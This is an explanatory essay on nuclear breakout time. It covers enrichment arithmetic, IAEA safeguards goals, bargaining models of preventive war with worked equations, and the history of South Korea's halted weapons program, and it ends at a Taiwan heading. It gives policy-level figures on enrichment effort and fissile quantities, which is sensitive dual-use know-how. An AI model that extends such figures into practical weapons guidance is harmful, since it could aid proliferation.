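# Breakout time and the value of delaying nuclear proliferation without stopping it

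## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Governments and analysts use it to judge how close a country with a nuclear industry is to having a bomb. "Breakout" refers to breaking out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and has agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state that breaks out abandons those promises and, according to *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021), tries to get a bomb before diplomacy or force can stop it.

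The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits much of the technology that a bomb program needs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, and inspections cannot remove the knowledge of how to run it. Outside powers have therefore often tried to delay another state's ability to build a bomb rather than end it, by means that range from negotiated limits and export controls to sabotage and air strikes. Whether the added months or years justify these measures depends a good deal on which period is being measured.

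### The two routes to fissile material

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, meaning atoms that split when even slow neutrons strike them. States obtain it in two ways.

One way to produce fissile material for a weapon is to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the fissile isotope that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. The other 99.3% is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a standard weapon uses uranium enriched to about 90%. The IAEA classes anything at 20% or above as highly enriched. Modern plants enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate a uranium gas into slightly lighter and slightly heavier streams. Operators link the centrifuges in chains called cascades.

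The other route is to produce plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) explains. The state cannot use this plutonium until a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

Most published breakout estimates cover centrifuges because most are about Iran, whose enrichment program was far more advanced than its plutonium work.

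### One bomb's worth, and the work of making it

The usual benchmark for "enough" is the significant quantity. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacturing.

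Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the significant quantity is not the minimum a bomb requires, although people often assume it is. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg. A skilled weapon-maker might therefore need less material than a breakout estimate assumes, and a beginner who wastes some might need more. In practice, the IAEA uses the significant quantity to set how often inspectors visit. If the agency halved the plutonium figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already short, so any change is politically contentious.

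The agency counts uranium as highly enriched from 20% upward, whereas breakout estimates usually assume enrichment to 90%. A stock of 60% uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 is therefore already a significant quantity by the agency's definition, while its estimated breakout time is still some days or weeks.

Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers per year. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, delivers about one. Henderson uses a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to give the work needed per kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from three starting points. The remaining figures are calculated from these, taking one significant quantity as about 28 kg of such uranium. The last column assumes a plant that delivers 6,000 SWU a year.

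| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 170.4 | about 4,700 | 9 to 10 months |
| Reactor-grade (3.67%) | 63.3 | about 1,800 | 3 to 4 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 17.7 | about 490 | 1 month |

The same centrifuges give a breakout time of nine months or one month, depending on the uranium the state has already stockpiled. Nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 20%, which surprises people. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, roughly 7 are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%. Negotiators therefore care as much about stockpiles as about centrifuges.

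These figures assume ideal conditions. In practice, centrifuges break, operators need time to rearrange cascades for higher enrichment, and outsiders have to guess how well the newer models perform. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), such guesses were enough to produce estimates ranging from three to six months based on the same June 2020 IAEA report.

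### Other clocks

A state that has completed a breakout has uranium gas but not yet a bomb. The time to a weapon also includes weaponization, in which engineers turn the gas into metal, shape it, and join it to components they have developed separately. Mounting the weapon on a missile takes more time.

The time a state needs to turn its material into a bomb is the least certain number in the subject, because it depends on what the state has already done in secret. The IAEA glossary gives one to three weeks for turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal parts, assuming the plants exist and every other component has been built and tested. Former US officials quoted by the Arms Control Association put weaponization in Iran at about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.

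Officials can seem to contradict each other when they are estimating different periods. In June 2025 General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, testified that Iran could make enough weapons-grade material for a simple weapon in one week, as CBS News reported. That same month Lillis and Cohen, in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*, reported for CNN that US intelligence thought Iran was up to three years away from producing a weapon and delivering it to a target. These statements could both be true, because Kurilla was counting only the last stage of enrichment, starting from a large stock of uranium already at 60%, while the longer estimate covered every step up to putting a warhead on a missile.

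Even when two agencies both estimate the time needed to build a bomb, they may mean different kinds of bomb. US analysts and Israel's Mossad agreed about Iran's uranium but not about the time needed to make a weapon. The US analysts allowed at least three months for a deliverable weapon, while Mossad thought a crude device possible in 15 days, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

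A deliverable arsenal takes longer than either, because it requires several weapons, some confidence that the design works, and missiles or aircraft to carry them.

The delay caused by a strike or an act of sabotage is the difference between two estimates of the time the state would need to get a weapon, one before the damage and one after. For the June 2025 strikes on Iran, JNS (2026), citing Reuters, gives estimates of three to six months before and nine to twelve months after. After such damage, officials also quote the time the state would need to rebuild what it lost. That time can be much longer than the delay, because a state that still has its enriched stock and a few spare centrifuges may reach a weapon long before it restores its old plants.

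All these estimates are based on what outsiders know about. An estimate for declared plants does not cover the covert route, or "sneak-out", in which a state makes its material at sites hidden from inspectors.

### Warning time, from 1946 to the IAEA

The idea of breakout time predates the term. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, and the committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal. The consultants wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that any workable plan must give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.

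The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor in the world. Because no nation could lawfully have one of its own, the existence of a national mine would itself be a warning sign, and nobody would need to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore.

A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think guards could prevent it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as their document is generally known, proposed to scatter the plants among nations, keep stocks small, and, where possible, treat the material to make it harder to use in a bomb. A seizure would then give other countries an immediate, public warning, and the seizing country would need "a year or more" to get enough weapons to matter in a war. Today's estimates stop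 earlier, at enough material for a single bomb. The consultants also expected a different response, in which the threatened countries would take over the plants in their own territory and prepare for atomic warfare themselves.

The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that Washington took to the United Nations. Under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty system, nations keep the dangerous plants and inspectors check on them, an arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had unanimously judged hopeless. Because a nation's ownership of such a plant is no longer a warning sign, the warning has to come from the inspections.

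*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) gives the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. For states where the agency had not yet ruled out hidden activities, the IAEA's 2001 glossary said inspectors should detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material still inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

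The agency based these goals on the time a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, but they match those times only roughly. A state that already had weapons-usable metal would need only seven to ten days, so it could finish the parts well within the one-month goal. The goals also cover only detection and allow no time to respond to what inspectors find.

### What a delay can buy

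Policymakers came to use breakout time to include the time available for a response. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, treated it in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) as the sum of detection time and action time. If Iran made no effort to hide a violation, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst, and the agency's board to need another week or two. If Iran did hide it, the evidence would probably come from environmental samples, which are dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces and send to laboratories. A first set would take at least two months and a confirming set another month. He estimated that a breakout time of seven or eight months would leave other countries three or four months to act, while a breakout time of two months would leave them none.

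One benefit of delay is time to detect a dash for the bomb and respond to it. A long breakout time provides that time, but it postpones nothing until the state dashes. It has value only if the state dashes, or decides not to because it expects to be caught.

Delay also allows time for the state's intentions or government to change. A leadership may lose interest in the bomb, find a protector, strike a bargain or fall from power. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran's nuclear decisions followed "a cost-benefit approach". The Arms Control Association bases its case on that remark, arguing that technical limits give diplomacy time to change the costs and benefits. This kind of delay is best measured in years. Ten extra months of warning would greatly help someone planning a response but would be of little use to someone waiting for a change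 of regime.

A strike may add a year to the time an undecided government would need to build a weapon, but it may also persuade that government that it needs one.

### Objections to the measure

While the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was still being negotiated, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia published one of the sharper criticisms of how breakout time is used. It argued that it makes little sense for a state to rush to produce enough material for only one bomb. Testing the bomb would reveal the state's intentions and leave it with no weapon to deter anyone, but without a test, other states could doubt that the bomb works. FPRI concluded that the important measure is "effective" breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for a weapon the state can rely on, which is longer than the "nominal" breakout time politicians quote.

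The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, agrees that a single untested bomb has little value. But this objection to measuring the time to one bomb's worth of material weakens as stocks grow. Kurilla testified in 2025 that Iran could produce enough material for one weapon in a week and for ten in about three weeks. With stocks that large, the remaining obstacle to an arsenal is weaponization.

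FPRI also doubted that more time to respond is worth much. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and that a government already racing for the bomb is unlikely to negotiate. A short breakout time might even deter better, because the state would know that others could respond only with force. David Albright, a physicist who tracks nuclear programs, agreed that a short breakout time leaves outsiders no choice except force, but he saw this as a reason to want a longer one. They disagreed about whether a government already racing for the bomb can be persuaded to stop. Neither side could cite a case in which outsiders had months to negotiate during such a race, so both relied on their judgment of the government in Tehran.

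The covert route is a more serious difficulty. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* acknowledges that US intelligence judged Iran more likely to use secret facilities than declared ones if it decided to build weapons. Outsiders have a poor record of detecting such facilities. Heinonen's Washington Institute paper lists the Soviet centrifuge program, which went undetected for years, along with programs in Iraq and Libya, a reactor in Syria and a centrifuge plant in North Korea that all came as surprises. Limits on declared plants help against one version of the sneak-out, in which a state carries low-enriched uranium from a known plant to a small hidden one. By the figures in the table, a hidden plant that starts from 3.67% uranium has little more than a third of the enrichment work left to do, so a cap on the declared stock slows it, but the cap does nothing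 against a wholly separate chain that runs from mine to centrifuge.

Breakout time also doesn't measure a government's intentions. Every country has a breakout time, including countries that nobody fears. Iran's fell from about twelve months to between three and six months between May 2019 and June 2020, yet the US State Department still reported that Iran was not engaged in key weapons work. The Arms Control Association warns that people who treat the first significant quantity as the point of no return will see a short breakout time as an argument for a military strike, which may lead the government to decide to build a weapon.

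Defenders of the measure concede most of this but say that critics mistake its purpose, which is to guide planning rather than to forecast what a state will do. According to the Arms Control Association, the Iran deal's limits were meant to make breakout harder and less attractive, not impossible. The IAEA takes a similar approach when it plans inspections. Its glossary specifies that analysing the paths by which a state could acquire material involves no judgment about whether the state intends to follow them. An estimate that assumes the worst about intent can still show whether one set of limits allows a longer breakout time than another, provided the assumptions stay fixed.

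That answer is fair on intent and reasonable on the single bomb. It is weaker on the covert route, because breakout time doesn't cover secret plants. Warning of a covert program depends on inspectors' access and on intelligence, so a policy that lengthens breakout time at declared plants but causes inspectors to lose access can leave the outside world with less warning than before.

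## Bargaining models of prevention and delay

Breakout time describes a state's capability, but its rivals still have to decide whether to attack it, offer it concessions to stop or leave it alone. Political scientists study that decision with bargaining models, in which two states divide something they both want and either can go to war instead of agreeing.

### The commitment problem

War is a puzzle in these models because it destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more.

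Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in every period. A would win a war with 90% probability, and the winner would take everything permanently. War would reduce A's payoff by 0.05 a period and B's by 0.15. A therefore expects 0.85 a period from fighting, while B expects to lose 0.05. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.85 and 1 leaves both states at least as well off as war would.

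Now suppose B will have a nuclear weapon next period, which would cut A's chance of winning to 50%. B could then get 0.35 a period by fighting, so A could keep at most 0.65 in peace. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, fighting today is worth 8.5 to A over the whole future. Waiting is worth at most 6.85, even if B concedes everything today. B would promise to ask for only 0.1 after it has the bomb, and both sides would be better off if it kept the promise. But A knows that nothing will stop B from asking for 0.35 once it is armed.

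In a passage that Bas and Coe quote in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Fearon wrote that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". A attacks to avoid that peace, not because it expects B to attack later. Robert Powell generalized the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that B could not compensate A even by conceding the whole stake now.

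Fearon and Powell took the shift in power as given, as when one economy outgrows another, but a government chooses whether to start a nuclear program. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) showed that when the shift is a choice, the risk of war depends on how well A can observe it. If A can see perfectly whether B is building a bomb, B doesn't start a program because it knows A would attack, so there is no war. If B can hide the work, it may try to finish a bomb before A finds out, and A may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building one.

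Neither side can settle on a fixed policy here. If B never built in secret, A would have no reason to strike on suspicion, and B would then be tempted to build. If B always built in secret, A would always strike, and B would do better to stop. In an earlier version of Debs and Monteiro's model, B therefore builds in secret with some probability, and A strikes with some probability. Bas and Coe replied that in the cases they had studied, the Soviet program of the 1940s and the Israeli program of the 1960s, the rival knew the program existed and was unsure only how far along it was.

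### The Bas and Coe model

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe built a model around that uncertainty about progress. An early version is a chapter of Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), and they published a later one as *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In each period, events run in this order:

1. A decides whether to attack. A wins a war with probability p if B has no bomb and pn if it has one. The winner takes the whole stake from then on, and the two states pay costs of cA and cB in every period. War ends the game.
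2. If A holds off, it offers B a share of the stake. B accepts or goes to war.
3. B decides whether to work on a bomb. The work costs B nothing, and B either does it fully or not at all.
4. Chance decides whether the work succeeds. B has to get through two stages, for instance making the fissile material and then building a working weapon. It masters the first with probability ε in each period and the second, once it has got that far, with probability λ.
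5. A receives intelligence. If B worked on the bomb, A finds out with probability τ. Separately, with probability σ, A learns which stage B has reached.

Both states value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is slightly below 1.

Take the case in which A knows that B has reached the last stage and the two have no deal. Once B has the bomb, A offers it just enough to prevent a war and keeps pn + cB a period. Over the whole future this is worth

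N = (pn + cB) / (1 − δ)

If A attacks before B succeeds, it gets

W = (p − cA) / (1 − δ)

If A tolerates the program instead, it can take the entire stake for the time being, because B would rather wait for its bomb than fight. Next period B has the bomb with probability λ, and otherwise A is back where it started. The value of tolerating, T, is therefore

T = 1 + δ[λN + (1 − λ)T]

A is indifferent when T equals W. Putting W in place of T and rearranging gives δλ(W − N) = 1 − (1 − δ)W. A attacks when the left side is larger than the right. With W and N written out, that condition becomes

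[δλ / (1 − δ)] (p − pn − cA − cB) > 1 − p + cA

The right side is what A gives up this period by fighting when it could have taken everything. The left side is what A could lose by letting B try once more. It combines the chance that B succeeds on that try with the fall in A's chance of winning, minus the war costs that peace would save. If B's program is very slow, B may prefer war to getting nothing, and A has to concede a little to keep the peace. Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that A never does better by attacking in that case.

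If the two sides together would lose as much from war as the bomb would shift to B, A therefore never attacks, however fast the program. In this model, a faster program makes B more hopeful of getting the bomb, so A can concede less while the work goes on. This is easy to miss because a faster program also looks like a stronger reason to strike.

### How slow is slow enough

With the numbers used earlier (p = 0.9, pn = 0.5, cA = 0.05, cB = 0.15 and δ = 0.9), the condition reduces to 1.8λ > 0.15, so A attacks if λ is above about 0.083. A program at that speed takes an average of 12 periods (1/λ) to produce a bomb. Attacking is always worth 8.5 to A.

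| B's chance of success per period (λ) | Average wait for the bomb | Value to A of tolerating | What A does without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 7.14 | Attacks |
| 0.25 | 4 periods | 7.58 | Attacks |
| 0.083 | 12 periods | 8.50 | Indifferent |
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 8.91 | Tolerates |

Suppose export controls or sabotage lengthen B's wait for a bomb from 4 periods to 20. A then no longer has a reason to attack. It gains 0.41 of one period's stake, so it should give up no more than that for the delay. B also gains, because it avoids a war it would probably lose. B still has about a 64% chance of getting the bomb within 20 periods, and is certain to get it eventually.

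The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. Coe doubted that a war would cost either side more than 5% of the stakes in perpetuity, and if B's cost falls from 0.15 to 0.05, A will attack any program with an average wait under 18 periods. If B's cost stays at 0.15 but δ rises to 0.95, the threshold is about 25 periods, because a more patient A cares more about the distant future in which B is armed. Coe thought a period could represent anything from three months to a year, depending on how quickly a government can decide on an attack and mount it. Nobody could use the model to set a real target for breakout time, but it does show that a rival can lose its reason to attack if a program is slow enough, and that this depends on how much the bomb would change as well as how soon it would come.

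### Watching and waiting

A usually doesn't know which stage B has reached. If A would tolerate a program that it knew to be in the last stage, it will also tolerate one that might be further behind, so B continues undisturbed until it succeeds. If A would attack a last-stage program, it monitors B and attacks when it learns that B has reached the last stage or when it has gone too long without news of B's progress.

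A's suspicion during a long silence depends on which stage is harder. If the last stage is harder, A becomes almost certain that B has reached it but not completed it. If the last stage is easier, A may never be sure, because B would probably have tested a bomb by now if it had reached that stage. With ε at 0.1 and λ at 0.25, A's estimate of the probability that B is in the last stage never rises above one in three.

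Much of what happens therefore depends on luck. B may pass through both stages sooner than A expected, as Coe thought the Soviet program did before its 1949 test. A's suspicion may build into a crisis that ends when new intelligence shows B is still in the first stage, which on Coe's reading happened with Iraq more than once in the 1990s. Without that intelligence, A may start a "mistaken" war while B is still far from a bomb. The decision is rational given what A knows, though A would have done better to wait.

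In this model, A can be mistaken only about B's progress, because B always wants the bomb and always works on it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A can make the worse mistake of attacking a state that has no program.

In their 2016 paper, Bas and Coe warn that slowing B's nuclear program can make B more likely to end up with a bomb, because A may wait longer before attacking. A small slowdown doesn't change how long A waits, so it lowers B's chance of success before the attack. A larger one usually persuades A to wait longer, and B's extra attempts more than make up for the lower chance of success on each.

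Two formulas in Bas and Coe's appendix show how large the effect of patience can be. With ε, σ and λ at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, B gets the bomb about 9% of the time if A attacks after a single period without reassuring news, and about 53% of the time if A attacks only on proof that B has reached the last stage. Halving λ lowers the second figure to 32%, still more than three times the first. Few slowdowns would move A all the way from the first policy to the second, but a smaller increase in A's patience also raises B's chances. Better intelligence can also raise them when A starts out poorly informed and quick to attack, because A holds off after each report that B is still in the first stage, and B gets another try.

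Delay still makes sense for A, which waits longer because waiting has become better for it than war. In the worked example, A gains from a slowdown that averts a war but makes it certain that B will get the bomb in the distant future. A government that cared only about keeping B from the bomb would consider the same slowdown a failure.

### When the two sides can make a deal

A and B can also agree that B will stop. Both must be better off with the deal than without it, so the deal must avoid some loss. In Bas and Coe's 2012 chapter, only war destroys value. If A would never attack, a deal avoids no loss, and A prefers to let B proceed rather than make the concessions needed to stop it. Even if some offer would stop B and leave A better off than war would, A will not make it when tolerating the program is better still.

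Where A would attack a last-stage program, a deal is possible if B expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. A can threaten to take away at most the war costs that the deal saves, cA + cB. It can punish B if it catches B cheating or if B succeeds and reveals its bomb. The deal holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] (cA + cB) ≥ λ(p − pn)

If A has a two-in-three chance of catching B in any period, this holds in the example for any λ up to 0.4. But if λ is below 0.083, A's threat to attack is not credible. A deal is therefore possible only when the average wait for the bomb is between about 2.5 and 12 periods.

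Delaying B's program can therefore help or hurt the chances of a deal. Slowing it from a 2-period wait to a 4-period one makes a deal possible, because B then gains less by cheating. But with a 20-period wait, no deal is possible, because B no longer fears an attack and A no longer has a war to avoid. Better detection of cheating avoids this drawback by widening the range of speeds at which a deal can hold.

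A deal with a state near the bomb must be more generous than a deal with one just starting a program, since the advanced state has more to give up. If B expects such an offer, it has a reason to start a program, or to refuse an early deal and carry on. A could try to prevent this by threatening to attack any state that cheats on an early deal, but B knows that when the time came, both sides would prefer the generous late deal to a war. Coe suggested that A might still carry out its threat to protect its reputation with other states that were considering a bomb.

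Bas and Coe developed this in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), concluding that a deal is most likely either early, while the program is rudimentary, or late, when A believes that B is close to success. An early deal rests on the threat of sanctions and a late one on the threat of immediate conflict. In between, B has made enough progress to hope for the generous offer, but A does not yet have enough reason to attack. Governments do seem to use their programs this way. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes states that bargain with their latency, or technical ability to build a bomb, and notes that a target will make concessions only if the state also gives an assurance that it will forswear the weapon. A state can therefore gain from a half-built program without ever intending to finish it, and outsiders who see the program grow will find it hard to tell whether the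 state wants a bomb or a deal.

### Comparing the model with the record

To test the 2016 model, Bas and Coe needed to know how close to a bomb each program had seemed to its enemies. They used US intelligence estimates, mostly from a compilation by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, and counted a program as nearing success when the earliest likely date for a bomb was four years away or less. They compared these estimates with a list by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps of preventive attacks and of occasions when leaders seriously considered attacking. The list ended in 2000, so they added later attacks on Iraq and Syria. They dropped the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they judged to be punishment rather than prevention.

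The results fit the model. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarizes the test, which used data on 219 peacetime cases. The likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when the program seemed close to success and 1.9% when it didn't. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed close.

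The second finding is much firmer than the first. The data contain at most 13 attacks (6 per cent of 219), so reclassifying a few could change the ratio. Causation may also run the other way, since a government already considering an attack will ask its analysts harder questions about the program. Bas and Coe had no access to estimates from Israel or other potential attackers, so they used American ones, reasoning that allies often share intelligence. Without declassified records, they also had to assume that outsiders seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005, but dropping those assumptions does not materially change the results.

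Coe warned in 2012 that there have been few nuclear programs, and that researchers who count each year in each country as a separate observation make their evidence look stronger than it is. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear agreements supports the later claims about deals, but the small number of programs also limits any test of those claims.

### What the model leaves out

For the study of delay, the model's most serious omission is a strike that only delays proliferation. War in the model ends the game, so A cannot bomb a plant, gain a few years and face the same decision again. Bas and Coe deliberately left limited attacks out of their 2012 article. They argued that fighting would happen for the same reasons whichever kind of attack A chose, and that the choice would depend on which was more cost-effective. A limited attack does less damage but may need repeating.

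That is reasonable for explaining why states fight, but less helpful for judging whether a delay was worth having. The example can give a rough answer. Suppose λ is 0.25 and a strike stops B's work for two periods, after which everything is as it was before. The strike is worth about 0.29 of one period's stake to A, because A gets two more periods of peace before it has to decide about the war again. If the strike also makes B more determined or drives its work underground, the strike is worth less and could do harm.

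The assumption of random progress also favours some conclusions over others. With a constant λ, a state that has spent ten years in the last stage is no nearer to a bomb than one that has just entered it. The assumption suits weaponization, where engineers proceed by trial and error, better than enrichment, where the number of centrifuges roughly determines how many weeks the work takes.

In the model, slowing B's program can remove A's motive for war altogether only because success might come at any time and the chance of it in any one period can be small. If A knew exactly when B would succeed, A would wait until the last safe moment and attack, and slowing the program would only delay the attack. Most real programs probably fall somewhere between these two cases. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe conceded that a constant chance of success suits nuclear weapons poorly, and considered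 a version in which the chance rises over time.

The model also treats each state as a single actor with fixed aims. B has no factions or elections, and it never loses interest in the bomb. This assumption is why a tolerated program is certain to succeed eventually. If B might give up for reasons of its own, extra time gives it more chances to do so, and some slowed programs will end without a bomb. This possibility is a large part of the usual case for delay. By leaving it out, the model understates what delay can achieve against an undecided government.

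### Containment and paying for restraint

In another essay in his dissertation, Coe considers options between all-out war and doing nothing, including arming, sanctions and rewards, all of which are costly for as long as they last. Keeping the peace by these means can end up costing both sides more than war would. He explains the Iraq War by the costs of arming.

In the example, this limits what A should pay for permanent delay. A would pay up to 0.15 a period to keep B from ever getting the bomb rather than fight. For a program with a 20-period wait, A would pay only about 0.11, because tolerating that program is already better than war. A delay measure that looks cheap in its first year may therefore not be worth its cost if A has to keep it up for decades.

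Containment can have a further benefit when A is unsure what B wants, a case that Bas and Coe exclude by assumption. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment short of war. This leaves a hostile rising state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so a rising state's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can dissuade the declining state from attacking even when the shift in power is large.

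William Spaniel is more hopeful about deals. In the bargaining game in Spaniel (2019), building a bomb costs the rising state something. The rising state doesn't build if the threat of preventive war is credible or if building is too expensive, so in those cases the declining state doesn't have to offer concessions. Otherwise, the declining state offers concessions that match the value of the program, and the rising state accepts at once. In *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, a plain-language summary, Spaniel concludes that explaining why a state got the bomb requires explaining why bargaining failed.

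Spaniel finds deals where Bas and Coe's 2012 chapter rules them out, and much of the disagreement is about the cost of a program. Bas and Coe treat it as negligible, so in their model, stopping a program that A would tolerate saves nothing. If the program is expensive, stopping it saves money that the two sides can share without any threat of war. Coe himself reported in a footnote that costly programs make deals easier to enforce but make war more likely when there is no deal.

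Spaniel's version is more favorable to delay. A slower program is worth less to the state that owns it. In the example, B's program is worth about 2.4 to B if A leaves it alone and the average wait is 4 periods, but only about 1.1 if the wait is 20. A measure that makes the program slower and more expensive reduces what A must offer B to hold back and increases what the two sides save by agreeing. Whether A then makes that offer or lets the slowed program run depends on how expensive the program has become for B.

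## South Korea, Taiwan and other programs abandoned while delayed

In Bas and Coe's model, a state never loses interest in the bomb, but real governments sometimes do. South Korea and Taiwan each started a secret weapons program under an authoritarian ruler, lost years to American interference and never got a weapon. The United States never threatened to attack either of them. Both relied on it for their defense, so it could threaten to withdraw its help instead. This leverage makes it hard to tell how much the delay contributed to the programs' end.

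### South Korea

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, had reason to doubt American protection after the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in his country. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han 2020) traces the weapons program to this withdrawal. A physicist and an explosives technician at the Agency for Defense Development began working on a bomb design in 1972, and in December 1974 Park authorized a larger effort, code-named Project 890. According to a 1978 CIA report analyzed in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon 2011), about fifty people worked on warheads, quarreled among themselves and "apparently made little progress".

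Park also had no plutonium. On 12 April 1975 his government signed a contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a small reprocessing plant (Choi and Lee, 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). South Korean officials called it a training facility, but American officials calculated that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, in a year of uninterrupted operation. South Korea's ambassador in Washington conceded that this point was "devastating", according to declassified files (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*).

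US officials had begun to piece together evidence of the program in the fall of 1974. A report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that November estimated that South Korea could have a bomb by 1980 if it violated international safeguards. An interagency study two months later estimated that developing a weapon and a missile to carry it could take up to ten years.

Washington approached the suppliers first. France said it would not object if South Korea canceled, provided someone reimbursed Saint-Gobain. Canada held up the nuclear cooperation agreement required for its sale of a power reactor to South Korea. It also broke off talks about a research reactor of the type India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. In the summer of 1975 Seoul accepted that the United States could veto the reprocessing of any fuel from American-supplied reactors, so even a finished plant would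 have had little fuel it could legally process.

The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, next asked Seoul to cancel the contract. His main threat concerned Kori II, South Korea's second US-built power reactor, which depended on a pending loan from the US Export-Import Bank. White House aides Jan Lodal and David Elliott set out this threat and an offer of help in other areas in a memorandum to Kissinger. South Korea's acting foreign minister refused in September and again in October, and complained that Washington had not objected to a much larger plant in Japan.

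By November, Kissinger's advisers saw an "element of bluff" in these refusals and recommended more pressure. As a fallback, they proposed a moratorium on the plant, which would let Park back down without embarrassment "while buying us time" to discuss South Korea's energy needs. Kissinger chose more pressure. South Korea canceled the contract in January 1976, and Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

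Project 890 went on for another eleven months, until Park suspended it in December 1976. Lodal and Elliott had warned Kissinger that even if the French deal fell through, "the basic incentives for ROK nuclear weapons development will remain". By December, American officials had told Park's ministers that the project endangered the alliance, and the US military had threatened to end support for South Korea's nuclear power program. Park had also received some reassurance in August 1976. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in the border zone, Washington sent warships and daily B-52 flights, a larger response than he had expected. The CIA thought Park was also more willing to stop because his weapon designers had performed poorly.

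Some of the work soon resumed. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and by September Park's missile engineers were back at work. The bomb designers had moved to conventional high explosives, which would also be useful for a nuclear weapon. In 1976 South Korea had begun negotiating with France for a facility to examine spent fuel (Kang and Feiveson 2001). Washington asked for a smaller one because it feared Seoul was laying the foundation for separating plutonium. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of current work on weapon design or reprocessing. It concluded that South Korea's leaders tolerated the remaining research because it "keeps Seoul's options open". Foreign suppliers would no longer sell the country a reprocessing plant, so it would have had to build its own.

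Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power soon afterwards, badly wanted the Reagan administration to recognize his government. Chun scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programs in 1981, according to Hayes and Moon, or in 1982, according to Han.

South Korean scientists kept some of the skills. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes a plutonium separation experiment in 1982 and laser experiments in 2000 that enriched 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of about 10%. The scientists had not reported any of this work to the agency. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, and the government said it had not known about or authorized the experiments.

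### Taiwan

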